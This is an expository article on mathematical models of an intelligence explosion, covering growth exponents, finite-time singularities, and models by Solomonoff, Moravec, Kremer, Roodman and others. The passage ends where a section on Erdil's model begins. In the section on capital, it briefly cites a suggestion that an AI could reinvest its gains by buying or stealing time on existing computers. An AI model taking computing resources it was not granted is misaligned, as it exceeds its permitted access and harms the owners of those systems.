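# Hyperbolic growth models of an intelligence explosion

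## Doubling times, exponentials and hyperbolas

Hyperbolic growth models of an intelligence explosion are equations for how fast artificial intelligence (AI) would improve if AI systems did the research that improves AI. An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design better AI systems, with or without human involvement.

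The idea of an intelligence explosion predates the equations used to model it. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind.

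Good did not say how fast this would happen. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had guessed that such machines would arrive in 1978 and that science would then develop explosively, but a note to the essay defines "explosive" only as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". That definition fits both a steady rate ten times the old one and a rate that never stops rising. Good also left open whether each round of redesign would be easier or harder than the last. A better machine is a better designer, but its job is harder because it has to improve on a better machine.

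In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers identified the assumption that the argument needs at this point. His "proportionality thesis" holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers also described how it might fail. A machine 10% more intelligent than its maker might produce a successor only 5% more intelligent than itself, which then produces one only 2.5% more intelligent, and so on. Intelligence would keep rising, but the total gain over the original maker would never exceed about 21%. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute named the unknown quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement results when a gain in thinking ability is used to improve thinking ability.

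### Doubling time

One way to measure such returns is to track the doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double. Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays constant.

Yudkowsky illustrates the point with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising more than 16,000-fold in fourteen doublings. This was slow for a nuclear chain reaction, because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If the neutrons that emerge at once had reached a factor of 1.0006 by themselves, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second.

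The reaction grows exponentially in both versions of the reactor because the doubling time is constant in each, even though one would have been a catastrophe and the other was a successful experiment. An intelligence explosion could likewise be dangerously fast without its doubling time ever shrinking. Growth is superexponential if its proportional rate keeps rising, whatever its initial speed, so that the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential, including those that started far ahead.

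### The growth equation

Many models of the feedback come down to one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the modeller's chosen measure of AI capability, and dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising at a given moment, in units of A per year. The constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p determines how strongly the speed depends on A, so that doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^p. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that economists often use this form because a single exponent covers both increasing and decreasing returns. Different authors write the exponent as r, φ or 1 + δ; p stands for all of them here.

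At p = 1, A grows at a speed proportional to its level. Each doubling requires twice the increase of the one before but happens at twice the speed, so the doubling time is constant and growth is exponential. At p = 0, the speed is constant, so A grows linearly and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. For p between 0 and 1, growth speeds up but the doubling time still lengthens; at p = 1/2, for instance, A grows with the square of time. For p below 0, growth slows even in absolute terms as A rises.

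The same reasoning works for any p. After a doubling there is twice as much ground to cover and the speed is 2^p times as great, so the next doubling takes 2/2^p, or 2^(1−p), times as long. When p is above 1 that factor is below 1. The doubling times then shrink by a fixed proportion, and a series that shrinks in this way has a finite sum. Suppose that the first doubling takes one year, and write q for 2^(1−p). All the doublings together take

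1 + q + q² + q³ + … = 1/(1 − q) years.

At p = 2, successive doublings take a year, six months, three months and so on, so infinitely many fit into two years. The table shows the same calculation for other exponents, each with a first doubling of one year.

| Growth exponent p | Length of second doubling | Time to grow 1,024-fold (ten doublings) | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
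| 0 | 24 months | 1,023 years | infinite |
| 0.5 | 17 months | 75 years | infinite |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years | infinite |
| 1.1 | 11.2 months | 7.5 years | 14.9 years |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 2 | 6 months | just under 2 years | 2 years |

For p above 1 the solution of the equation is

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − t/T)^(1/(p−1)),

where A₀ is the starting value and T is the date at which the denominator reaches zero and A goes to infinity. With p = 2 this is the hyperbola of school geometry, and the whole family takes its name from it: hyperbolic growth. The date T is a finite-time singularity. If g is the proportional growth rate at the start (0.1 for 10% a year), then T = 1/((p − 1)g), so the date depends on only two numbers, today's growth rate and the amount by which p exceeds 1.

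Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, stress that any positive value of that excess, however small, produces a singularity. A small excess can be very hard to measure. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 11.2 months with p = 1.1 and 12 months under an exponential, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. Yet a small error in p greatly changes the date of the singularity. With the same first doubling, raising p from 1.1 to 1.2 reduces T from 14.9 years to 7.7. Within this family of equations, all superexponential growth leads to a singularity, but some other growth laws outrun every exponential without ever reaching infinity.

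The value of p also depends on the scale the modeller picks for A. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess ratings. A rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so when a player's strength grows exponentially, their rating grows linearly. The same improvement has p = 1 on the strength scale and p = 0 on the rating scale, and neither scale is obviously the right one. This particular change of scale does not remove a singularity, because a quantity and its logarithm go to infinity on the same date.

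### Elasticity and the knife-edge

Economists describe relations like these with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1%. If a restaurant hires 10% more cooks but keeps the same kitchen, and serves about 5% more meals, the elasticity of meals with respect to cooks is about 0.5. The growth exponent p is also an elasticity, because a 1% increase in A raises the speed of progress by about p%.

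*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses an example that shows why one is the dividing line. A system has 200 units of input, produces 20 units of output and reinvests 2 of them, so its inputs grow by 1%. Once inputs have doubled to 400, growth of 1% takes 4 units, so at the same rate of reinvestment output must also have doubled, to 40. If output is 44, inputs grow by 1.1% and the next doubling comes sooner, while if output is 36, they grow by 0.9% and it comes later.

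A constant doubling time therefore needs an elasticity of exactly one. In *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994), Robert Solow, one of the founders of modern growth theory, showed how much even a small deviation matters. He was criticising models that assumed exactly constant returns to capital. Other economists had noticed that slightly diminishing returns would make permanent growth impossible in such models, and Solow worked out what slightly increasing returns would do.

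Suppose output rises with capital to the power 1.05. Then 20% more capital yields slightly more than 21% more output, a departure from proportionality that Solow thought might be undetectable in practice. If the country also invests a tenth of its output and its capital stock is worth about one year's output, then g is 0.1 and output becomes infinite in 1/(0.05 × 0.1) years, or about 200. Pushing that date a million years away would take an exponent of 1.00001, which nobody could tell from 1. Solow wrote that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to count on p being exactly 1, the kind of case economists call a knife-edge.

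This is a good argument against assuming p = 1 for convenience, but a weaker argument that exponential growth must be rare. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the knife-edge appears when one first assumes a power law and then treats p as random, so the conclusion depends mostly on the assumed form. The exponent can also change over time. Davidson and colleagues expect returns to diminish more steeply as any system nears its physical limits, so a process might have an exponent above 1 for a while and fall below 1 later.

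### What the infinity stands for

Some growth theorists have kept p = 1 because they find the alternatives implausible. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, quotes a paper that sets two requirements for any plausible account of knowledge: knowledge must not become infinite at a finite date in the future, and it must not have started from nothing at a finite date in the past. Only exponential growth meets both. An exponent above 1 violates the first requirement, while an exponent below 1 violates the second because the curve, traced backwards, reaches zero at a finite date.

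Sandberg replies that the tests are too demanding because they require a very abstract model to hold for all time. A model with a singularity may fit the present and the near future well, then stop applying before the critical date. The same is true of exponential models. A biologist can fit an exponential to the growth of a young bacterial colony without predicting that the bacteria will outweigh the Earth.

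Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Sandberg lists "infinite progress" among the meanings of "singularity" and remarks that few, if any, find it plausible, with the physicist Frank Tipler's theory about the end of a collapsing universe as the one possible exception. Solow said of the 200-year calculation that it "should never be taken literally". The word "singularity" has caused some of the confusion. Chalmers separates a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity, from a loose one, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. He uses the word in an intermediate sense, for Good's explosion, with or without any divergence. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues also observe in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, that people now call any rapid takeoff a "Singularity", including takeoffs whose mathematics has no singularity.

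Physicists often encounter finite-time singularities and interpret them as the point where a model breaks down. Johansen and Sornette describe them as idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". One of their examples is a coin spinning down on a table. Its rattle speeds up as if towards an infinite rate, and then the coin lies flat. The formula for the rattle describes this speed-up well until near the end, when some effect it leaves out takes over.

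For AI, the usual guess is that the neglected effect bends the curve into an S. Genewein and colleagues note that frictions in finite systems typically reduce growth rates long before a singularity, and Davidson and colleagues treat accelerating growth as always being part of an S-curve. This leaves open where the curve would bend. In 1962, Good worried that a ceiling might keep machines below gifted humans, but he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists.

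A hyperbolic model has to fail before the date T at which it predicts infinite capability, which raises a fair question about its usefulness. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* answers that a hyperbola might fit for only a short time and still fit over an enormous range of capability, if the plateau lies many orders of magnitude above the start. The strength of this answer depends on p. Suppose the cases in the table have a hard ceiling at 1,024 times the starting level. With p = 2, growth reaches the ceiling about 17 hours before the two-year date, so T is an excellent forecast of when the ceiling arrives. With p = 1.1, growth reaches the same ceiling after 7.5 years, halfway to a T of 14.9 years, and nothing in particular happens at T. A ceiling that took effect gradually would slow both curves sooner.

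## Computers that speed up their own designers: Solomonoff, Yudkowsky and Moravec

Some of the earliest equations for Good's feedback loop concern computer hardware, which already had a long record of regular doublings. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling. People now use "Moore's law" loosely for many such trends in computing, with doubling times of about one to three years.

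### What a fixed doubling time assumes

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky describes asking the inventor Ray Kurzweil about a chart that extended Moore's law far into the future. The chart showed the same steady trend continuing after a $1,000 computer matched a human brain, until one had a billion times a brain's power. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this treated the doubling time as fixed, regardless of who did the engineering. Since engineers produce each doubling, he thought the pace should be "a function of the engineers", and faster engineers should produce faster doublings.

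The historical record fits one doubling per two calendar years and one doubling per two years of thinking equally well, because all of it comes from people whose brains ran at a constant speed. The two rules give different predictions only when the thinkers speed up. Yudkowsky imagines minds a million times faster than ours, which could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and asks whether they would still need 18 months to produce the next generation of hardware. He also gives the opposing argument that transistor counts are solid measurements, while any deeper model needs "knowledge" and "difficulty", which nobody measures. That is true, but extending the measured curve also requires guessing that it would stay the same if much faster minds replaced the researchers.

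### Solomonoff's growing community

Suppose that computing power has been doubling every two years and that AI researchers running on the newest chips take over the work. Once the chips are twice as fast, so are the researchers, and the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. This is the p = 2 case with a first doubling of two years, so the whole series takes four years.

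*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* credits this example to Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference. In his own essay, Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from a slower trend and used a different mechanism. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that cheaper computing buys more artificial researchers. When they equal the human research community in size, the total has doubled and the halving time falls to two years. His equations are

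dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

Here c is the size of the research community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. The computing that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1. R is yearly spending on machine researchers, in units such that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price. The constant A, about 0.173, makes x double every four years for as long as c stays at 1. Together the equations give

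dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Once c is large, the squared term dominates, so p is 2 and c goes to infinity at a finite date for any positive R. Solomonoff gives the wait as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. An exact solution shortens each by about a tenth of a year. Cutting the budget a hundredfold adds only 17 years to the wait, because the existing researchers meanwhile keep making computers cheaper.

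In 1985 Solomonoff guessed that hardware to match one brain cost ten million dollars, and that ten thousand such machines would match the computer science community. Forty years of ordinary progress would reduce the cost of those machines from 100 billion dollars to 100 million. Spending ten million a year from then on gives R = 0.1, and the model's growth becomes infinite in about 2036, if someone has worked out by then how to program the machines.

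Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. The weak point in his equations was the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. That fall had so far depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He remarked that "infinity is a bit high" and instead forecast a community at least 100 times as large within the 11 years. Even that forecast depends on the equations holding almost to the end, because in them the community becomes 100 times as large only about six weeks before the infinity, when the cost of computing would be halving every two weeks.

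### Researchers who run on chips

The four-year series appears in a message to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technological change. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Yudkowsky (1996) assumed that computer power doubles every two years, then changed this to every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. He concluded that computer power goes to infinity four years after the computers doing the research reach human equivalence. This figure assumes that the researchers move to faster chips only at the end of each doubling. If they upgraded continuously, it would take only 2.9 years.

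A later version of the argument, which the blogger Papworth (2005) copied out in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, gave the date as 2021. That date came from comparing trends in computing speed with an estimate of the human brain's raw processing power, which assumes that matching the brain's hardware is enough to match the mind. By 2013 Yudkowsky strongly rejected this method of predicting when AI would arrive. The failed date is evidence against the starting point of the series, but it doesn't test the feedback argument, because the feedback begins only when AIs can do the research.

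Chip engineers already use computers, but Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, uses a thought experiment to argue that this feedback has been weak so far. If Intel's engineers had to work with ten-year-old computers, he guesses, a doubling of chip speed might take 19 months instead of 18, and with computers from ten years in the future it might take 17. He then supposes that the engineers are themselves software running on the chips, along with the rest of the economy. Chips six doublings ahead would then make everything they do 64 times as fast. One commenter objected to the Intel guesses, saying that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on 1998 hardware.

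The trend might also falter. Two days after the 1996 message, Eugene Leitl (1996) replied in the same thread that computer power was not doubling every two years, because memory bandwidth was hardly rising and progress came in jumps. *Sustained Strong Recursion* deals with stalls by measuring them in the researchers' subjective time. If chips stagnate for ten subjective years while the researchers run at 64 times human speed, about eight weeks pass for everyone else.

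### Where the singularity begins

The economist Robin Hanson had made a more basic objection on the same mailing list. He said that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky answered that a recursive Moore's law would outpace any growth in a task's difficulty. The roboticist Hans Moravec's equations show that this claim is too strong.

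Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, modeled the world's knowledge W and the speed of computers V. He first assumed V = exp(W), so that each equal addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor. If a constant number of humans adds knowledge at a steady rate, V grows exponentially, as in the ordinary Moore's law. If computers do the research instead, dW/dt = V, and V follows a hyperbola. If humans and computers both do research, the singularity comes exactly one doubling time, as measured in the humans-only case, after the computers' contribution equals the humans'.

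He considered V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". A better sorting algorithm and a better circuit multiply each other's benefits, but much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger store of it takes more computing. He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and speed. Growth still reached a singularity with V = exp(√W) and with V = W², which results if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. With V = W, growth was only exponential.

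The reason is easiest to see if knowledge comes in equal pieces, each of which yields a new generation of machines. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, it finds the next piece in 1/n of the time the first generation took. The total time is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows slowly but without limit. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which stays below 1.65. The table gives these totals in units of the first generation's time.

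| Speed of the nth generation | Time for 10 generations | Time for 1,000 generations | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 2.93 | 7.49 | infinite |
| n^1.1 | 2.68 | 5.57 | 10.58 |
| n² | 1.55 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 2^(n−1), a doubling each time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the exact boundary. Since every power above 1 produces a singularity, he tried an equation that rises faster than x and more slowly than any such power:

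dx/dt = x(1 + log x).

Its solution, starting from x = 1, is exp(e^t − 1), a double exponential. At t = 3 this curve has reached 194 million, compared with 20 for an ordinary exponential, but it is finite at every date, so it is superexponential but not hyperbolic. Squaring the factor in brackets produces a singularity at t = 1. Multiplying the original equation by a further factor, built from the logarithm of the logarithm, gives a triple exponential that also never reaches infinity, and Moravec found that he could go on adding such factors. For machine generations, the boundary between speeds that produce a singularity and speeds that don't lies near n × log n × log log n and so on, only slightly above the first row of the table.

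### How hard the next improvement is

The computer scientist Aaron Roth, a sceptic, came to the same equations in *Takeoff Speed*, a toy model he shared on the forum LessWrong. An AI system's intelligence I depends on the research R accumulated so far, and the system does research at a speed proportional to I, so I and R correspond to Moravec's V and W. If I is the square root of R, intelligence grows only linearly with time. If I is R to the power 2/3, it grows with the square of time. If I is log R, it is still below 17 after a million time steps. Roth regarded I = R as the case without diminishing returns. Since even that gives only exponential growth, he thought an intelligence explosion would require a research problem with unusually high returns.

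The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed the baseline I = R, which assumes that each clever idea adds the same absolute amount to a system's ability. He argued that in practice ideas more often improve efficiency by a percentage, say 10%. If a system with an ability of 10 gets 100 ideas that each add 1 unit, it ends up 11 times as capable as it began. If each idea adds 10% instead, it ends up nearly 14,000 times as capable. Percentage gains correspond to Moravec's V = exp(W), which is more than enough for a singularity. Roth agreed that percentage gains made linear feedback more plausible and said that he had not thought of this.

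Chess programs provide some evidence for Roth's logarithmic case. Their ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years while computing power and the performance of algorithms grew exponentially, according to a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. But chess ratings are logarithmic, so the same record also shows exponential growth in playing strength. The toy model depends on how fast a system does research at each level of ability, which chess results do not measure on either scale.

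### The people and money behind Moore's law

Subscribers to the Extropians list also objected to Moravec's equations. In the 1999 thread *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney, who had recently presented similar mathematics, doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns diminish and coordinating more computers and people wastes effort. Another subscriber replied that such exercises tried to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

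As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes, Moore's law needed ever more labour and capital to keep going, so a constant research force did not produce the steady doublings. This weakens one of Yudkowsky's arguments. He reasoned that if difficulty rose along a regular curve steep enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could have made only slower-than-exponential progress, but their progress was in fact exponential. This inference holds for a fixed number of engineers, but a growing number can make exponential progress against a steeper curve.

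Yudkowsky accepts that Intel invested exponentially more researcher-hours and money, but replies that computing power doubled faster than the investment did. He cites Carl Shulman's remark that Intel does not employ 343 million people. Christiano made the same defense in his reply to Roth.

The comparison gives an estimate of the returns to research, r, which is the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 5, to take an illustrative value, each doubling of computing power takes about 15% more research than the one before, because 2^(1/5) is about 1.15. Researchers running on the chips do that research at twice the speed, so each doubling takes about 57% as long as the last, compared with 50% in the original series. If the first doubling takes two years, the singularity comes after 4.7 years instead of four. The doubling time stops shrinking only when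 r falls to 1, where each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before. The need for more researchers therefore delays the singularity a little when r is well above 1 and prevents it when r is 1 or less.

Capital is a harder problem, because thinking faster does not get a factory built sooner. *Sustained Strong Recursion* avoids this by assuming robots that speed up along with the chips, though Yudkowsky says there that the scenario is not meant to be realistic. If every doubling included six months of physical work that no amount of thought could shorten, the doubling time would level off at six months and growth would become exponential. His 2013 paper suggests that an AI could reinvest its gains without waiting for new chips, by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing time on existing computers.

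### Faster researchers and smarter ones

None of the equations describes how a smarter mind would find ideas that a faster one would miss. In Solomonoff's equations the number of researchers grows, and in Yudkowsky's series the researchers get faster. Moravec's V stands for the memory and speed of computers. Roth calls his variable intelligence, but it affects the model only through the pace of research, so it could stand for any of these. Yudkowsky conceded in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that merely speeding up researchers "dodges the really difficult and interesting part of the problem".

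Yudkowsky expects smarter researchers to matter most. He thinks adding minds helps least, making them larger or faster helps more, and designing them better helps most. A chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's brain volume, but no chimpanzee could do in four years what a human does in one. Solomonoff's equations assumed that n times the computing would produce exactly n times the science. After finishing his essay, he thought it might produce much more, because the parts of one large machine can share everything in full detail, while two scientists can communicate only in words.

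*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* sketches three possibilities for the returns on cognitive reinvestment. If each further step in performance takes exponentially more computing, the process soon stalls. If AI research behaves like the world economy, where clever people have reinvested their discoveries for decades, growth stays roughly exponential and AI raises its rate gradually. Yudkowsky leans towards the third possibility, an explosion, and cites human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains were apparently not becoming exponentially harder to produce. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence is also indirect, because natural selection finds improvements very differently from an engineer who understands the design.

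## Population and economic history as a hyperbola, and the same curve applied to AI

Human history contains a much longer record of a similar feedback loop. More people have more ideas, and those ideas have let the Earth feed more people. Several researchers have fitted hyperbolas to this record, and the best-known of these curves goes to infinity in November 2026.

### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population down, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people differ from flies because they can communicate. They can form coalitions until humanity as a whole is playing a game against nature, and a bigger coalition may play it better. The three engineers therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people. They fitted their equation to 24 estimates of world population between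 the time of Christ and 1958, with this result:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The power of 0.99 corresponds to a growth exponent p of about 2.01, so each doubling takes about half the remaining time. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve, which goes to infinity in mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The exact day, Friday the 13th, was a joke. It was Heinz von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

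The three also calculated how accurately people in earlier centuries could have predicted the date from the population evidence they had. By their estimate, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) put the population for mid-November 2026 at about 8.3 billion. The growth rate peaked at 2.3% a year in 1963 and has since fallen to 0.9%, according to Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023). The table compares the formula with world population figures up to 1990 from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) and, for 2022, with a figure from Our World in Data.

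| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth until the next row, by the formula | Actual yearly growth until the next row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| 2022 | 37 billion | 8.0 billion | | |

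The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), says that the predictions seemed remarkably accurate until about 1993. The totals support this, but the growth rates show the failure much earlier. In 1970 there were 13% more people than the formula predicted, so the total stayed close to the curve for another two decades even though actual growth had fallen behind the formula's. The growth rate therefore shows sooner than the total whether a hyperbola still holds.

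With p near 2, a distant hard ceiling would have stopped the growth only shortly before the predicted date, but population left the curve decades early, without running out of food or space. Cohen attributes this to people choosing to have fewer children, a possibility he says von Foerster did not allow for. The equation leaves it out, but the 1960 paper discusses it and calls for a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold population steady, which would have meant roughly halving the birth rate. MacEachern notes that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

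The forecast was also conditional on population continuing to grow as it had for two thousand years. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who had meant it partly as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that such extrapolation is hopeless. The engineers had fitted a curve to the past without a detailed account of what was producing it, so they could not tell from the fit when the cause would stop working.

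### Why more people meant faster growth

The economist Michael Kremer proposed such an account. He assumed that output Y depends on technology A, on the number of people N and on a fixed amount of land:

Y = A N^α

The power α is below 1 because each extra person has less land to work with, so income per head falls as the population grows. The population rises when income per head is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below, so better technology eventually supports more people at the same standard of living. If land accounts for a third of output, so that α is 2/3, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.

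Kremer then assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. An invention costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a million, so twice as many people produce twice as many useful inventions. The growth rate of technology is then gN, where g measures how inventive each person is. Since population follows technology,

growth rate of N = gN / (1 − α).

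A growth rate proportional to N means that dN/dt is proportional to N², which is hyperbolic growth with p = 2.

Kremer tested this on estimates that begin a million years ago with 125,000 people. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about 0.52 percentage points higher, and growth was near zero when population was near zero, as the theory requires. Extrapolating that relationship from the 3 billion people of 1960 would give an infinite population in about 2023. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another. Those with more land, and so more people at the start, had faster technological change. This evidence does not depend on the shape of the world population curve.

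In a more general version of the model, the hyperbola depended on a growing number of inventors. Kremer let inventions also depend on existing technology, as the economist Charles Jones had suggested, and looked for values that would fit both the long record and modern growth. With plausible figures, the speed of technological progress is proportional to N^1.2 × A^0.4. If the population N stays fixed, progress is slower than exponential, because the exponent on technology A is below 1. Technology alone could have produced the hyperbola only if that exponent were about 4. The doubling of technology after the Second World War would then have made its growth rate eight times as high, which did not happen.

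### How the loop broke

In the simple model, population adjusts instantly to what technology can support, but people can only have children so fast. As technological progress sped up, population growth eventually fell behind, and income per head began to rise. Richer families had more surviving children at low incomes but fewer at higher incomes. Kremer lists possible reasons for the reversal, including more education and the rising value of women's time. Population growth then fell, and the supply of inventors stopped accelerating.

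The acceleration thus helped to end itself by making people rich enough to behave differently. The model can still produce steady growth afterwards, because a population growing at a constant rate can sustain a constant rate of invention.

The blogger Scott Alexander discussed what this could mean for AI in an essay about von Foerster's curve, based on a conversation with Paul Christiano and published in audio by SSC Podcast (2019). In the old loop, wealth produced more people, and more people produced more ideas. The loop broke once wealth stopped producing more people, but AI could close it again if money could buy artificial researchers.

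### Output with random shocks

Total output could in principle keep accelerating after population growth slows. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) therefore fitted a hyperbolic equation to gross world product, the total value of what the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Roodman added random shocks with lasting effects. A good century leaves a larger economy, which then tends to grow faster, and a plague or war sets back later growth. The model gives a range of possible histories and a range of dates for the singularity, with a median date of 2047.

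The fitted growth exponent is about 1.5, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 41%. The industrial-age economy first grew faster than the model would have predicted from earlier history, but since about 1970 it has grown more slowly than predicted.

Without shocks, a hyperbola with p = 1.5 that goes to infinity in 2047 requires growth of about 7% a year in 2019, but the world economy was growing at about 3%. The same curve drawn through that rate would reach infinity around 2086. Output may be repeating what population did in the 1970s, when the total still seemed to be on track but its growth rate had already fallen below the curve. Roodman's model also allows for random slowdowns of this kind, so a few slow decades do not rule the model out.

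### A curve or a few steps

*Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), by the economist Robin Hanson, instead divides the same history into three eras, of hunting, farming and industry, each with its own roughly constant doubling time. Output grew about a hundred times as fast in each era as in the one before. On this reading, growth accelerated during the transitions between eras and was close to exponential the rest of the time. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested that another era could begin within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

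The two readings differ on growth within the farming era. A hyperbola requires the growth rate to rise throughout that era, while Hanson's modes require a roughly constant average rate. Kremer's own table favours Hanson here. Population grew from 5 million in 5000 BC to 170 million in the year 1, which is about 0.07% a year. It then grew to 610 million by 1700, at about 0.08% a year, although there were by then many times more people to have ideas. From 1700 to 1990, growth averaged 0.75% a year.

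Kremer's fitted slope also describes the farming era poorly. It implies that growth from 5 million to 170 million people should have taken about 37,000 years, but in the table it took 5,000. Growth from 170 million to 610 million should have taken about 800 years but took 1,700. The slope fits well overall because the modern figures, with their large populations and high growth rates, dominate the calculation. Their dominance also makes the slope sensitive to new data. TechSpot reports that adding United Nations figures up to 2023 weakens the link between population size and growth.

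In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, questions whether the early figures can support any such comparison. He regards many of them as little better than guesses, and thinks most of the apparent hyperbola comes from the jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution. The datasets also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Kremer's figures from 10,000 BC to 1900 come from a 1978 atlas by McEvedy and Jones. Angus Maddison's widely used estimates draw heavily on the same atlas for dates before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). DeLong (1998) based estimates of world output on Kremer's population figures.

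Kremer had anticipated part of this objection. If someone undercounts the population in one period, growth up to the next period looks too fast, so random errors make small populations appear to grow quickly, which works against his theory. He also pointed out that McEvedy and Jones seemed to think of history as a series of technological steps, so they were unlikely to have built a hyperbola into their guesses. These are fair answers to the charge of bias, but the guesses are still not measurements, and the modern figures still dominate.

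The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found a pattern between a single curve and a set of steps. He used a different set of population estimates, starting in 10,000 BCE, and an equation whose growth exponent rises from 1 towards 2 as population increases. Growth was roughly exponential until about 3000 BCE, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years, and then gradually accelerated. Around 1700 it switched to a much steeper curve, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

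The curve reaches infinity in 3130 if fitted before the switch and in 2030 if fitted after it. Extrapolating from the earlier curve would therefore have missed von Foerster's date by 1,100 years, far more than the 110-year error claimed for a prediction made in Elizabeth I's time. A hyperbola can fit each period well without predicting a change in the underlying process. Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, which also looks doubtful because the population is already about 8.3 billion and the United Nations expects it to peak at around 10.3 billion late this century.

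If the history is one noisy hyperbola, further acceleration is expected and the recent slowdown needs explaining. If growth instead rose in a few steps, the only transitions so far have been to farming and to industry, and two cases provide very little evidence about when a third would happen.

### Erdil's hyperbolic takeoff

Ege Erdil's *Hyperbolic takeoff* (2022) uses the equation more narrowly, to estimate how long the growth would take once artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, not when it will arrive. AGI here means AI that can substitute for human effort. Because there is no past example of AGI to measure, Erdil takes the growth exponent from economic history and estimates the pace from the AI industry.

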